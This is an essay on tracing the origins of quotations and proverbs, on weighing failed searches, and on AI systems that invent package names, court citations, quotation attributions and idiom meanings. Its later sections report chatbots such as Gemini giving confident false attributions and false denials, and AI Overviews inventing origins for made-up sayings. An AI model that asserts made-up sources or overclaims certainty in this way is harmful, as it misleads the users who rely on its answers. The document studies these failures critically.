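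Several newspapers reported the speech at the time, including the "loud cheers" at the end. This is about the best evidence possible for a speech made before sound recording, and it establishes that Gladstone said the words. At that stage it was also reasonable to guess that he had coined them.

Shapiro then searched another database and found the sentence in an article by J. E. Morse in the *Louisiana Law Journal* of April 1842. Morse put it in quotation marks while arguing that late punishments in criminal cases are worse than useless. So Gladstone was repeating something at least 26 years old, and Morse probably didn't invent it either, since writers seldom put quotation marks around a sentence they made up.

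The new edition's introduction, which The Volokh Conspiracy reprints, adds an 1838 Mississippi newspaper. It also includes a line that a reader in Honolulu found in an 1815 book, "Justice delayed is little better than justice denied". Gladstone was five years old then, so he can't be the source of the underlying formula, though Morse could just conceivably have picked up the maxim from a young Gladstone.

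Older texts express the same thought in other words. William Penn wrote in 1693 that "To delay justice, is injustice", and credited the idea to the law. A book from 1646 has much the same statement in its title. These texts show that the thought is old, but they are weak evidence of how old the exact wording is.

Shapiro concluded that the maxim was a proverb by the early nineteenth century and that Gladstone's speech popularized it. The early date is well supported. The claim about the speech is plausible, but Shapiro's only evidence for it is that Gladstone was famous and the audience cheered. Showing that the speech spread the proverb would require comparing how often people used it before and after 1868.

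### "There ain't no such thing as a free lunch"

*Bartlett's Familiar Quotations* credited the saying "there's no such thing as a free lunch" to the economist Milton Friedman, who used it as a book title in 1975. Many science fiction readers credit Robert Heinlein, who used its acronym, TANSTAAFL, in a 1966 novel. Members of the American Dialect Society's mailing list kept finding earlier examples. Clements (2006), in *"no such thing as (a) free lunch" (1943)*, reported examples from 1946 and 1943; the earliest he had known of on the list was from 1949. Shapiro (2009), in *"There Ain't No Such Thing as Free Lunch" (1938)*, reported finding the saying in the *El Paso Herald-Post* of 27 June 1938 after many years of trying.

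The 1938 article is a fable titled "Economics in Eight Words". A king kills his economists one after another because they cannot summarize their subject briefly, until the last one tells him, "There ain't no such thing as free lunch." The sentence has eight words because there is no *a* before *free*. Most people now include the *a*, so an exact search for the familiar wording would miss this article.

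The fable appeared without its author's name. O'Toole (2015), in *Modern Proverb*, described a copy in *Public Service Magazine* that credits Walter Morrow of the *New York World-Telegram*. This was a promising lead on the author and perhaps on an earlier date. But O'Toole could see only a Google Books snippet from volumes dated 1937 or 1938, so he warned that the details "should be checked on paper" and asked whether anyone had access to either publication. *The New Yale Book of Quotations* now credits Morrow.

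A byline is good evidence that Morrow wrote the fable, but weaker evidence that he thought of the punch line. He certainly wasn't the first person to deny that lunches are free. American saloons used to offer free food to people who bought drinks, so the remark was an obvious one to make. The etymology site Wordorigins gives several early examples in *free lunch (no such thing as) / TANSTAAFL* (2023), and O'Toole's *Why is it that a free lunch is never free* (2009) adds two more.

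| Date | Words in print | Sense |
|---|---|---|
| 24 December 1897 | "There is no such thing as a free lunch in all Europe" | Mostly literal, from a returning consul who had to pay for his pretzels |
| 22 October 1898 | "Why is it that a free lunch is never free?" | A one-line joke |
| 2 November 1909 | "there is no such thing as a free lunch" | Figurative, in a political comment |
| 27 May 1917 | "There is no such thing as a free lunch" | Literal, about saloons |
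| 27 June 1938 | "There ain't no such thing as free lunch" | Figurative, the punch line of the fable |
| 7 February 1946 | "There ain't no such thing as a free lunch" | Figurative, the same fable retold |

The saying was already in use in its modern sense in 1909, when Heinlein was two and Friedman had not been born, so neither coined it. Morrow has the best claim to the version with "ain't", but nobody yet has a good claim to the one with "is".

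### "Backwards and in high heels"

Professor Buzzkill's podcast episode *Forward and in High Heels* (2020) finds no evidence that Ginger Rogers said the line many people credit to her, that she did everything Fred Astaire did, but backwards and in high heels. The line became famous when the Texas politician Ann Richards used it in her keynote speech at the 1988 Democratic convention.

Richards certainly said it, but she credited the broadcaster Linda Ellerbee, and Ellerbee said she heard it from a passenger on a plane. Testimony like this helps eliminate candidates, since people don't often disown a good line of their own. It can't identify the author if the last known source is an unnamed passenger.

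The earliest known source in print is a 1982 panel of *Frank and Ernest*, a comic strip by Bob Thaves, in which a character says that "Ginger Rogers did everything he did…backwards and in high heels." The panel shows that the line existed by 1982, but not that Thaves thought of it, because cartoonists sometimes use jokes they have heard. Ralph Keyes, who wrote the reference book *The Quote Verifier*, therefore asked him. Thaves replied that readers had suggested some of his lines over the years, but that he was pretty certain this one was his own.

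Thaves's answer is more convincing than a flat claim of authorship would have been, because he volunteered that he used other people's material. But it is still only his memory of one joke among a great many, and he had some reason to want the credit.

Professor Buzzkill also reports that Ronald Reagan used the line before Richards did, that people credited it to his adviser Faith Whittlesey, and that it circulated widely in the early 1980s. The exact dates matter because we would expect uses from 1983, after a popular comic strip had printed the joke, but a use from 1981 would probably mean that Thaves had misremembered. Professor Buzzkill treats Thaves as the best attribution until somebody does more research, which seems right.

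### Mark Twain and the good walk spoiled

People usually credit "Golf is a good walk spoiled" to Mark Twain, who died in 1910. O'Toole (2012), in *Adage*, found that the first known writer to credit Twain was Allan Michie, who did so in passing in the *Saturday Evening Post* of 28 August 1948. *Reader's Digest* repeated the attribution from the *Post* that December.

There used to be a simple argument against Twain. Standard reference books dated the joke to 1913, and Shapiro told Visual Thesaurus that the earliest example he could find in newspaper databases was from after Twain's time. This argument has since collapsed:

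- O'Toole (2010), in *Quote*, took the joke back to a 1903 book on lawn tennis, which credits some tennis players named Allen.
- O'Toole (2022), in *A good walk spoiled*, added an example from 1901 that credits a "well-known jockey".
- In March 2024 Shapiro found an Australian newspaper of July 1899 that credits a man named Sam Loates.
- Within hours, O'Toole (2024), in *Earlier Citation for "Golf" Quotation*, answered with a London newspaper of 29 December 1897. It has "good walk spoiled" in quotation marks and names nobody, so he concluded that the joke was already in circulation.

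A few days later, a contributor named Peter Morris pointed out that Loates was a jockey, and very likely the one the 1901 writer meant.

Twain was alive in 1897, so he could have made the joke. But no source now known connects him with it until 38 years after his death, although people wrote about the joke during his lifetime and credited others. Newspapers quoted Twain eagerly, so this is strong evidence against him. Seybold (2017), in *Golf is a good walk spoiled*, a post on a website about Twain, also thinks it unwise to credit him. Seybold rejects Gladstone too. The attribution to Gladstone depends on an anecdote that circulated in 1924, more than ten years after a Liverpool newspaper had treated the joke as a cliché.

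Shapiro calls people like Twain "quote magnets". He told the magazine GOOD that anyone who assumes every Twain quotation is apocryphal "won't be wrong very often", and that Franklin, Lincoln and the baseball player Yogi Berra attract quotations in the same way. In an interview with Michigan Public (2017), O'Toole attributed this to listeners being prepared to laugh when they hear Twain's name. A speaker who can't remember where a joke came from therefore has more reason to credit Twain than to credit Sam Loates.

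WGBH's *Lincoln Said What* (2017) notes that most misattributed quotations were not contrived to deceive, although people have invented a Lincoln who opposed Prohibition and a Lincoln who championed labor. Qatar Tribune's *That Wasn't Twain* lists some of the ways O'Toole has found that quotations get credited to the wrong person. One is confusion between people with similar names. Another is crediting a real person with words spoken by an actor portraying them. GOOD gives the example of "I can see Russia from my house," which the comedian Tina Fey said while impersonating Sarah Palin. O'Toole's list also includes pure fabrications, which AI systems now produce as well.

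A quotation researcher should want more evidence for a line attributed to Twain than for one attributed to a forgotten jockey, because few people would credit a borrowed joke to the jockey.

### Grades of verdict

The form of citation in Shapiro's books depends on how good the evidence is. If he has the original source, he cites it, as with Alexander Graham Bell's first words on the telephone, which are in Bell's notebook for 10 March 1876. If he doesn't, he usually writes "Quoted in", followed by the oldest publication he has found. If there is substantial reason to doubt that publication, he writes "Attributed in", as with Bill Gates's supposed remark that 640K of computer memory ought to be enough for anybody, which he traces only to an April 1993 magazine.

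Researchers can then note how serious the doubt is. Admiral David Farragut supposedly shouted "Damn the torpedoes!" at the Battle of Mobile Bay in 1864. Shapiro's earliest source is a book from 1878, and the words don't appear in the reports participants filed after the battle, so he concludes that Farragut probably never said them. He is more definite about Paul Revere's "The British are coming!", calling it apocryphal because the colonists would have thought of themselves as British.

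The volunteers who edit Wikiquote, a collection of quotations, sort them by similar principles. Under its quotability guideline, a notable person's name alone proves nothing, because anyone can attach it to a quotation. Editors need the author's own work or a reputable, independent secondary source, such as a newspaper report from the time. A published collection of quotations is good evidence that a line is famous but not that the supposed author said it.

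| State of the evidence | Shapiro's books | Wikiquote |
|---|---|---|
| Original work or record | Cites the original | "Quotes" (formerly "Sourced") |
| Only a secondary source, with no strong reason for doubt | "Quoted in" | "Attributed" |
| Only a secondary source, with substantial reason for doubt | "Attributed in", often with a note | No separate grade in the guideline, though some pages have a "Disputed" section |
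| Traced to somebody else | Under the true author, or under the familiar name with a correction | "Misattributed" |
| No adequate source | No standard form | On the discussion page, as "Unsourced" |

Readers who use both Shapiro's books and Wikiquote can misread the word "attributed". Shapiro uses it as a warning, while on Wikiquote it means that a reputable source supports the attribution.

Both also deliberately print some quotations under the wrong name. In *They didn't say it first*, Shapiro explains that he lists some under the person readers expect, with a note giving the facts. Wikiquote asks editors to move a popular misattribution to a separate section instead of deleting it. As with the OED's entry for *abacot*, a reader has to read what the editors wrote, not just check that the item is listed.

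### How far the wording may vary

People tend to shorten quotations. The Wilson Quarterly's *Who Said It?* notes that Churchill's "blood, toil, tears, and sweat" became "blood, sweat, and tears". It also traces "No plan survives contact with the enemy" to the Prussian field marshal Helmuth von Moltke, who expressed the idea less concisely. It is fair to credit Moltke with the idea, but presenting the short version as his exact words misquotes him.

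Sigmund Freud's "Sometimes a cigar is just a cigar" is a harder case. Shapiro's earliest source for those words is a book from 1973. In 1961, the historian Peter Gay credited Freud with saying that a man sometimes craves a cigar simply because he wants a good smoke, which makes the same point in different words. Gay's version is evidence that the story about Freud is older than 1973, but it doesn't show that Freud said the famous sentence. It isn't strong evidence that Freud said Gay's version either, because Gay was writing more than twenty years after Freud's death.

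Counting the changed words is a poor way to decide such cases. Replacing "ain't" with "is" in the free-lunch saying doesn't change its meaning, whereas the 1909 and 1917 examples have identical wording but different meanings. The saloon customer in 1917 was explaining that he had to buy a drink first. Wikiquote's guideline sets no threshold for changed words either. It classes "let's get out of here, Joe" as a trivial variation on "let's get out of here", and says that exact words matter for a poem, while the underlying meaning may be enough for a scientist such as Newton.

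How much variation in wording a researcher accepts should depend on the claim. Putting words in quotation marks under a person's name means claiming that the person used those words, so spelling or translation may differ but little else. A researcher dating a proverb can accept looser wording, as long as the sense is the same and people would recognize it as the same saying. By that standard, the 1903 remark that "to play golf is to spoil an otherwise enjoyable walk" counts as an early form of the golf joke.

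A forerunner can resemble the later quotation even more loosely. Languagehat's *The Truth Behind Familiar Quotations* describes O'Toole's work on the six-word story that Hemingway supposedly wrote, "For sale: baby shoes. Never worn." O'Toole found more than a dozen variations going back to 1906. In one from 1921, a newspaper reader reports an advertisement for an unused baby carriage and suggests it as a movie plot. The 1921 version shows that the idea was in circulation, but calling it the same quotation would be a stretch.

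### Why the earliest known source is provisional

The earliest known source of a saying can show that a later person didn't coin it. As with single words, though, researchers may still find an older example. New finds can only move the earliest known use further back, unless they show that a source was misdated.

A source sometimes contains a hint that a phrase is older than the source. When the *New York Times* printed "There's a sucker born every minute" in 1883, it added "as the gamblers say". This casts doubt on the tradition that the showman P. T. Barnum coined the phrase, and suggests that the *Times* was not the first to use it. In another of his columns, Shapiro describes a comic novel of 1922 in which a husband exclaims "His ex-butler did it!" The joke works only if readers already know the cliché "the butler did it", so the cliché must be older than the novel.

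A newly found source can also undermine an attribution without identifying another speaker. Shapiro had a 1969 article in which socialite Babe Paley says a woman can never be too rich or too thin, which gave Paley priority over the Duchess of Windsor. He then found a 1967 *Chicago Tribune* article that credits the line only to "one of the Beautiful People" and refers to a gossip column from the previous spring, which he had not been able to find. So many standard attributions have failed this way that he worries quotation books could consist mostly of a huge "Anonymous" section.

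O'Toole deals with this by treating his articles as drafts. He says that the question of who said something often has no final answer, but that "approximate solutions can be iteratively improved over time", and he adds an update history when he revises an article. Older pages elsewhere are often not updated. The interview in which Shapiro placed the golf joke after Twain's time is still online, with no note that he has since found the joke in an 1899 newspaper.

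## What a failed search shows

Shapiro's early search for the golf joke in newspapers from Mark Twain's lifetime and his assistant's search for "Go west, young man" in the *Terre Haute Express* both found nothing, but only the second was close to conclusive. The searches differed in coverage, the probability that a search would find the item if the item were real. Interpreting a failed search requires at least a rough estimate of its coverage.

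### The argument from silence

Historians make an "argument from silence" when they conclude that an event didn't happen because a writer who should have mentioned it did not. In a passage from his manual of historical method, reprinted by Scriptural Mormonism (2024), Gilbert Garraghan says such arguments have solved many problems about legends and disputed authorship, but he also lists failures. In one case, the Council of Nicaea had banned two bishops from holding sees in the same city, but neither Augustine nor the elderly bishop Valerian knew of the rule when Augustine became a bishop. Anyone who concluded from their ignorance that the council had never made the rule would have been wrong.

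Garraghan also quotes the explanation that the ancient historian Josephus never mentions the massacre of infants at Bethlehem because he either hadn't heard of it or thought it too minor among Herod's crimes. But people can explain almost any silence this way, and this explanation assumes that the massacre happened. It is more useful to ask how likely Josephus would have been to mention a massacre if there had been one.

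The philosopher Sanford Goldberg has studied the everyday inference "if that were true, I would have heard about it by now". In the Illinois Times, he describes a friend who used it to deny that extreme poverty had fallen sharply over two decades. Poverty had fallen, but news outlets had paid little attention. The same inference works for the Eiffel Tower, since anyone who hasn't heard that it collapsed can be confident that it is still standing. Goldberg says the inference assumes that the facts are easy to observe, that competent reporters would succeed in publishing them, and that the reports would reach the person making the inference.

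Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, list the five conditions in Goldberg's fuller account. The person must rely on a source, the source must cover the subject reliably, and enough time must have passed for a report to appear. The source must contain no report, and the person must be someone who would have noticed one. An AI system that reads only the first few search results can fail this last condition even when the answer is on the web.

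They also agree with another philosopher, Axel Gelfert, that the evidence must have spread beyond whoever first recorded it. The proverbs on Margaret Bryant's slips were recorded decades before the dictionary came out in 1992, but someone searching printed books before then would have missed thousands of them.

Pedersen and Kallestrup argue that if these conditions hold, the much-criticized slogan "absence of evidence is evidence of absence" is correct. For most claims in the source's field, the person would have evidence of the claim if and only if it were true, so having none is a good reason to disbelieve it.

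Motives can make silence harder to interpret. *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* suggests that a source's silence often reflects a conflict between what the source wants people to believe and outside constraints on what it can say. Someone credited with a good line has a reason not to deny writing it, so the lack of a denial is weak evidence of authorship. Linda Ellerbee's disavowal of the Ginger Rogers line was much more informative than silence would have been.

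### Putting numbers on it

Milstead's *Religion and Arguments from Silence* describes two attempts to make the argument from silence precise. In 1966 John Lange concluded that it needed a probabilistic form, but he doubted that historians could find the probabilities, because an event may be the only one of its kind. In 2014 Timothy McGrew proposed estimating three probabilities for an event that a writer doesn't mention: that the writer noticed it if it happened, that he recorded it if he noticed it, and that the record survived and is known to historians if he made one. The product of the three is approximately the probability that historians would have the evidence if the event had happened.

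This is the same quantity as coverage. Let *p* be the probability, before the search, that the item is real, and let *c* be the coverage. Assume also that there are no false matches, so that a search for an invented item always fails. A search can then fail in two ways. The item may be real and the search may miss it, which has probability *p*(1 − *c*), or the item may be invented, which has probability 1 − *p*. After a failed search, the probability that the item is real is the first of these divided by their sum:

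*p*(1 − *c*) / [*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)]

Suppose *p* is 0.5. With coverage of 0.95, the probability that the item exists after a failed search is 0.025 / 0.525, or about 5 percent. With coverage of 0.4, it is 0.3 / 0.8, or 37.5 percent. Only the first search gives good grounds for saying that the item is probably invented.

| Probability before the search | After a failed search, coverage 0.4 | After a failed search, coverage 0.95 |
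|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 37.5% | 5% |
| 90% | 84% | 31% |

The bottom row shows that if there was already good reason to think an item real, even an excellent search that finds nothing leaves nearly a one-in-three chance that it is. The item's source therefore matters, because a sentence somebody copied out of a newspaper starts with a much higher probability of being real than one somebody made up to test a search engine.

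Coverage falls quickly when a search depends on several steps. If each of McGrew's three probabilities is 0.9, coverage is about 0.73, and silence lowers the probability that the event happened from 50 percent to 21 percent. If each is 0.67, coverage is 0.3 and the probability falls only to 41 percent, so silence is weak evidence that the event didn't happen.

Milstead applies this to an argument by the Victorian critic Walter Cassels. Cassels claimed that Papias, a second-century bishop, did not know the Gospel of John, because the later historian Eusebius doesn't report that Papias mentioned it. Papias's evidence and Eusebius's must each pass all three of McGrew's tests, so there are six steps. If the probability at each step is 0.6, coverage is below 5 percent, and Eusebius's silence is almost no evidence that Papias didn't know the Gospel.

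An AI system's search can likewise miss a phrase that exists. To find it, somebody must have written the phrase down and somebody must have put the text online. The search engine must then index the page and return it for that query, and the model must notice the phrase. If each of these five steps has a 0.9 probability of success, coverage (the probability of finding a phrase that exists) is 0.59. A failed search would then lower the probability that the phrase exists from 50 percent to only 29 percent.

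Repeating a search helps only if the second search might succeed where the first failed. Two independent searches, each with coverage of 0.4, have a combined coverage of 0.64. Running the same query twice on the same database generally adds nothing.

Lange was right that these numbers are mostly guesses, but a rough estimate is often enough. To make one, a researcher could run the same search for each of a hundred proverbs known to be real and count how many it finds. The proverbs would have to resemble the one in question, since sayings in a famous dictionary are easier to find than sayings from one county.

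The coverage of a search also depends on which claim the searcher is testing. Suppose somebody had searched the web for "You can't lick a badger twice" before Jenner posted it and had found nothing. An established English idiom appears in many places online, so coverage for a currency claim would have been very high, and one failed search would have been enough to reject it. Coverage for the claim that somebody had once said the sentence would have been close to zero, so the failed search would barely have changed how likely that claim was.

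### What lowers coverage

Databases of old newspapers depend on software that turns pictures of pages into text, and the software misreads faded or broken type. If it reads 95 percent of words correctly and its errors fall at random, an exact search for a ten-word sentence will match a given copy only about 60 percent of the time. Searching for three distinctive words from the sentence raises this to 86 percent but also returns more irrelevant results. A search is less likely to miss a saying that many newspapers printed, because the software would have to misread every copy.

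Many of the archives that quotation researchers use require a subscription. An AI system that can search only the open web covers less than Shapiro does, even if it searches much faster.

An exact search misses text that uses different wording, even when the scanning is perfect, as with the 1938 free-lunch fable. Sayings that people pass on mainly by speech may not appear in any text, which was the OED's early difficulty with "very traffic".

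Recent remarks are hard to find because transcripts take time to appear and search engines take time to index them. The same search may have much better coverage a month after a speech than an hour after it. A language model answering from memory also cannot have learned about events after its training text ends.

In small languages, most of these problems occur together. Even two failed searches would be poor evidence that nobody uses a word like the shorter Ojibwe term for blueberry pie.

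### Registers of software packages

When a list is complete, an item's absence from it can be decisive. Fallacy Files' *Appeal to Ignorance* gives the example of a timetable. If it lists every departure and shows none for a given place and time, there is no such departure. AI researchers call the assumption that a list is complete the "closed world assumption".

A failed search of a software package index is strong evidence that a package can't be installed from that index. Programmers download reusable code from public indexes, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, and language models writing code sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. Unlike an idiom, which can exist without anybody recording it, a package can be installed from PyPI under a given name only if PyPI has an entry for that name.

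*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) examined 199,840 responses by five models to programming questions, all produced in April 2026. Between 3.6 and 5.0 percent of the packages each model mentioned did not exist. An earlier study of models from 2023 and 2024 found averages of 5.2 percent for commercial models and 21.7 percent for open ones.

All five models invented the same 104 package names, so agreement among them is not independent confirmation that a package exists. Churilov suggests that they learned the same informal names from similar training text or overextended the same naming conventions.

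Even with registers this good, the first versions of the study overcounted. Churilov had compared the names with saved lists from 2025. When he checked 2,464 of the suspect names against the live indexes in November 2026, 161 belonged to packages that already existed when the models named them. Another 54 were the names Python programmers use to load a package in their code, which often differ from the names they use to install it. The index lists only the install names. The corrections reduced every model's rate by about a fifth.

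The new procedure is a good model for establishing absence. Churilov checked each index with two separate methods, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, and counted a name as absent only if every check returned "not found". He recorded timeouts and server errors as "unknown", because a search that doesn't finish can't show that a name is absent.

He also judged each name as of when the model produced it. Of the 2,282 invented names, 25 were registered within about six months, so a later check would find them in the index and might wrongly conclude that the model had not invented them. A check could also mistake a real name for an invented one, because at least 23 of the names models suggested had belonged to malicious packages that the indexes later removed.

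Finding a name in a register can mislead as well. In "slopsquatting", an attacker registers a name that models tend to invent and waits for programmers to install it. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) found that half of the invented names their detector flagged were already on PyPI, as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. This violates the formula's assumption of no false matches, because a name like *pil* is in the index but isn't the package the model's code needs.

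Software can check a model's package names automatically because a complete list of packages exists. *PackMonitor (2026)* proposes monitoring the names as the model writes, with the aim of eliminating invented ones. Nobody could do the same for idioms, because no complete list of them exists.

### Court records

A court citation is also unusually easy to check, because it identifies where the decision should be. In one ruling in researcher Damien Charlotin's database of AI-related decisions, a judge tried to find *Hogan v. Allstate Insurance Co.*, which a party had cited with a docket number, a date and a number in the legal database Westlaw. The Westlaw number led to no case, and the courts' electronic filing system had none between those parties. The judge wrote that "as far as the Court can tell, this case does not exist", which was, if anything, cautious, since both searches were in exactly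 the places where the case should have been.

The lawyer Steven Schwartz drew the wrong conclusion from a similar failure in *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made invented citations famous. ChatGPT had given him several decisions that he could not find using his firm's usual methods. According to Fortune (2023), he told the judge he had thought ChatGPT was getting them "from some source I did not have access to". He assumed that his search had low coverage. That would have been reasonable for a folk saying, but not for US federal appeals court decisions, which legal databases collect very thoroughly.

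The opposing lawyers handled the same gap better. In *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*, Willison quotes their statement that they could not find one of the decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, "by caption or citation". This told the judge how they had searched, so he could assess the coverage himself.

The *Varghese* decision then got into the databases because the judge attached a copy of it to his ruling as an example. Westlaw and Lexis both initially took in its full text and added links to the cases it cited. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes how, within days, the companies replaced the text with an image that readers couldn't search. Both databases have also sometimes linked an invented case to a real one with the same citation, so a searcher has to compare the case names as well as the citation numbers.

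Some legal databases are incomplete. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a Free Law Project tool that compares citations with a collection of more than 18 million and flags those it can't find. Federal dockets are in one central system, but most American cases are in state courts, whose records are more scattered. A flag on a state case is therefore weaker evidence that the case was invented than a flag on a federal one.

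The tool also can't show whether a real case supports the point it's cited for or contains the words quoted from it. A reader can settle the second question by opening the decision. The full text is complete, so a quotation that isn't in it is false, even though the case is real.

Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases involving invented material by 23 November 2026. The count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, a decline Charlotin attributes mainly to better AI models and tools. The fourth quarter had 117 cases with more than a month left. Lee (2026) reports in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that a separate tracker of British cases had reached 100, suspected and confirmed, by late October.

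These counts are also incomplete. At the end of 2025, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put Charlotin's total at 712. His current total includes 944 cases from before 2026, so he has apparently found more than 200 older cases since then. In June 2026, UNC Law Library compared his 1,058 American cases with 889 that carried a warning on Lexis and 797 on Westlaw. Lexis and Westlaw were probably missing many cases, though the three lists may use slightly different criteria.

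Charlotin's database generally includes a case only when a court has found or implied that a party relied on invented material. It leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed or that the court never mentioned, so a lawyer's absence from it is weak evidence that the lawyer's filings contain none.

### Jon Wiener's unattributed quotation

In *Adventures With AI*, a column for The Nation, Wiener (2026) describes trying to trace a quotation he had saved a couple of weeks earlier without noting its source. It began "Minnesota shifted the political landscape in unfathomable ways" and praised the state's organizing and nonviolent protest. He thought it referred to Minneapolis forcing ICE, the federal immigration agency, to end its operations there in February 2026.

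Wiener first asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, who had said it. Gemini named Bruce Springsteen, at the "No Kings" rally in St. Paul in late March. Wiener had watched the rally live, and when he checked the video, the words weren't there. Gemini then credited Senator Bernie Sanders at the same rally, and explained why Sanders had said them. Wiener checked and rejected this too. Gemini next named the writer Naomi Klein, who had not been in St. Paul, and then Ezra Levin, a leader of the group that organized the rallies, who it said had posted the words online. When Wiener asked for the source, Gemini withdrew the claim and said it had been "hallucinating".

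Wiener suggested that the quotation might not come from the rally at all. Gemini then attributed it to Klein again, this time at a benefit linked to protests against a Minnesota oil pipeline. Those protests had failed to stop the pipeline, so the quotation made no sense there. Asked again for a source, Gemini replied that "after a rigorous check" no such quotation existed from Klein, Springsteen or Sanders. It also wrongly said that the St. Paul rally with Springsteen, which 200,000 people had attended, had never happened.

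Wiener then tried the free versions of two other chatbots. Microsoft's Copilot answered that there was "no record anywhere" of the sentence or anything close to it, including in news, transcripts, archives and social media. Anthropic's Claude answered that it could not find the quotation, and that the wording did not appear "in any of the major sources" on the events in Minnesota. It suggested that Wiener might have a paraphrase or a wrong attribution, that the words might come from a speech, newsletter or social media post that was hard to trace, or that an AI tool might have invented them. Wiener liked Claude's answer best. He doesn't report finding the true source.

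Gemini's attributions were the worst answers, because it never produced a source connecting the words to any of the speakers. But they were specific, so some were easy to refute. One viewing of the complete video of Springsteen's speech was enough to show that he hadn't said the words at the rally. Gemini's later denial that Springsteen, Sanders or Klein had ever said them was a much broader claim, and supporting it would have required searching nearly everything the three had said or written. Its denial that the rally took place was false, and a single news report would have corrected it.

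Copilot could reasonably have said that it found no source, but saying that none existed required more evidence than any chatbot could have had, even though that answer sounds more careful than Gemini's guesses. No search covers every archive, transcript and social media post, and Wiener's own saved copy was already a record of the sentence. The probability that a source existed was also high before the search, because people who ask who said a long and specific sentence have usually read or heard it somewhere. If that probability was 95 percent, a failed search with coverage of 0.4 would still leave it at 92 percent, and even coverage of 0.95 would leave it at 49 percent.

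Claude first claimed only that a search had failed, and most of the reasons it suggested were ordinary causes of low coverage. Its remark about "major sources" went further. To support it, Claude would have needed to search all of those sources, and it didn't name any of them. Wiener doesn't report whether Claude ran a search at all. If it was answering from memory, even saying it had been unable to find the quotation was misleading, because it hadn't looked.

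## Whether explaining an invented saying is a mistake

An AI system that finds no trace of a saying can still explain it, because working out what a sentence might mean doesn't require any record of people using it. English speakers do this all the time with new sentences. But telling someone that English has a saying with that meaning requires the kind of evidence that dictionary editors look for. Many of the AI Overviews that people mocked in April 2025 did both, and they were much better at interpreting the words than at judging whether anyone used them.

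### What the question takes for granted

A presupposition is something that a sentence takes for granted without stating it. A speaker who denies the sentence or turns it into a question usually still takes the presupposition for granted. "The saying comes from Wales", "The saying doesn't come from Wales" and "Does the saying come from Wales?" all presuppose that the saying exists.

The question "What does this saying mean?" presupposes that the saying exists. Anyone who replies with a meaning accepts that assumption, and the person asking will reasonably conclude that the saying is established, even though neither of them has said so. To avoid endorsing the saying, the person replying has to address the assumption, for instance by mentioning that they have never heard the saying.

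Most of the people who tested Google typed a sentence followed by the word "meaning", which could be a request to look up an established idiom or for help with an unfamiliar sentence. People who add that word probably have an established expression in mind most of the time, so it was sensible to guess that the sentence was one, but Google didn't tell readers that its system had guessed.

The system can misjudge a short query in other ways too. Mehta (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews are way too chatty and personal*, describes a Reddit user who searched for "you mean a lot to me" and got an AI Overview that seemed to be flirting. The user had mentioned the phrase, but the system responded as if the user were sincerely saying it to the system.

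### Orland's defense

Orland makes the best case for Google's answers in *Google search's made-up AI explanations for sayings no one ever said, explained*, which Ars Technica published soon after the badger post. He asks readers to imagine a child who wants to know what "you can't lick a badger twice" means. An adult would probably say they had never heard the phrase, or ask where the child had heard it. If the child persisted, the adult would think about what licking and badgers might stand for, recall similar idioms and put together a plausible answer. Orland argues that Google's model does something similar, and that the user had asked for an attempt at a meaning.

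The badger answer is a pretty good interpretation. "Lick" can mean to defeat someone thoroughly, which is close to tricking them, and the result resembles "Fool me once, shame on you". The answer also mentioned badger baiting, which Orland assumed the model had invented until he looked it up and found it was real. Other answers made connections that the phrases' inventors probably hadn't intended. For "A deft cat always rings the bell", Google mentioned the old idea of belling the cat, and for "two cats are better than grapes" it correctly noted that grapes can be toxic to cats.

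The defense can go further than Orland takes it. Novels, song lyrics and messages from colleagues often contain figurative sentences that no reference book lists, and a plausible reading may be all the reader needs. A system that explained only documented expressions couldn't help with a new line of poetry.

An invented saying can also have more than one interpretation. When two PC Gamer staff members asked about "Never cook a processor next to your GPU", one answer explained it as a joke about badly matched computer parts and the other as a warning against repairing a graphics card in the oven. Both readings are reasonable, although each was worded as the meaning of an established saying.

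Orland's comparison with the adult therefore supports interpreting unfamiliar phrases, but not the way Google usually did it. The adult first admits that the phrase is new to them, and most of the AI Overviews did not. Orland agrees that this was a fault, and he blames much of the annoyance on an "unearned confident tone" that made a best guess sound like the accepted meaning.

### Invented origins

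Some answers also said where the phrases came from. Google attributed "a dog never dances before sunset" to the film *Before Sunrise* and "There are always two suns on Tuesday" to the film of *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, but neither film contains the line. Orland considers answers like these the worst, and he is right to treat them differently from the interpretations. An interpretation of a nonsense phrase can only be more or less plausible, but whether a film contains a line is a matter of fact that anyone can check against the script.

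The badger answer contained a less obvious mistake of the same kind, the claim that the badger part of the phrase "likely originates from" badger baiting. People did once bait badgers, but a man testing a search engine invented this phrase in 2025. The word "likely" doesn't help much, because it expresses doubt about where the idiom came from but not about whether it exists. This is probably why, as Orland noticed, the answers seemed so confident even when they contained words like "probably" and "suggests".

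Google explained "beware what glitters in a golden shower" with a Greek myth in which Zeus takes that form, and Orland wrote that he was unaware of any such myth. He added a correction after readers pointed out that Zeus came to Danaë as a shower of gold. That he hadn't heard of the myth was weak evidence that it didn't exist. But the correction shows only that the myth is real. The phrase could still be entirely new, because a fact about one of the words in a phrase is no evidence that anybody uses the phrase.

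Links to real web pages can mislead readers in the same way. The page that Google cited for "milk the thunder" was real but didn't contain the phrase. When Straight Arrow News repeated the search later, Google highlighted entirely different sources. If an explanation stays the same while its sources change, it probably didn't come from any of them.

### Google's response

Google calls these queries "false premise" searches, which is a fair description, since the premise is that the phrase is established. In the same statement to Android Authority, the company said that AI Overviews sometimes appear for such searches "in an effort to provide helpful context", and that they are about as accurate as Featured Snippets, the web page extracts that Google displays above its ordinary results. But the most helpful context is that the premise is false, or at least doubtful, and most of the answers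 left this out.

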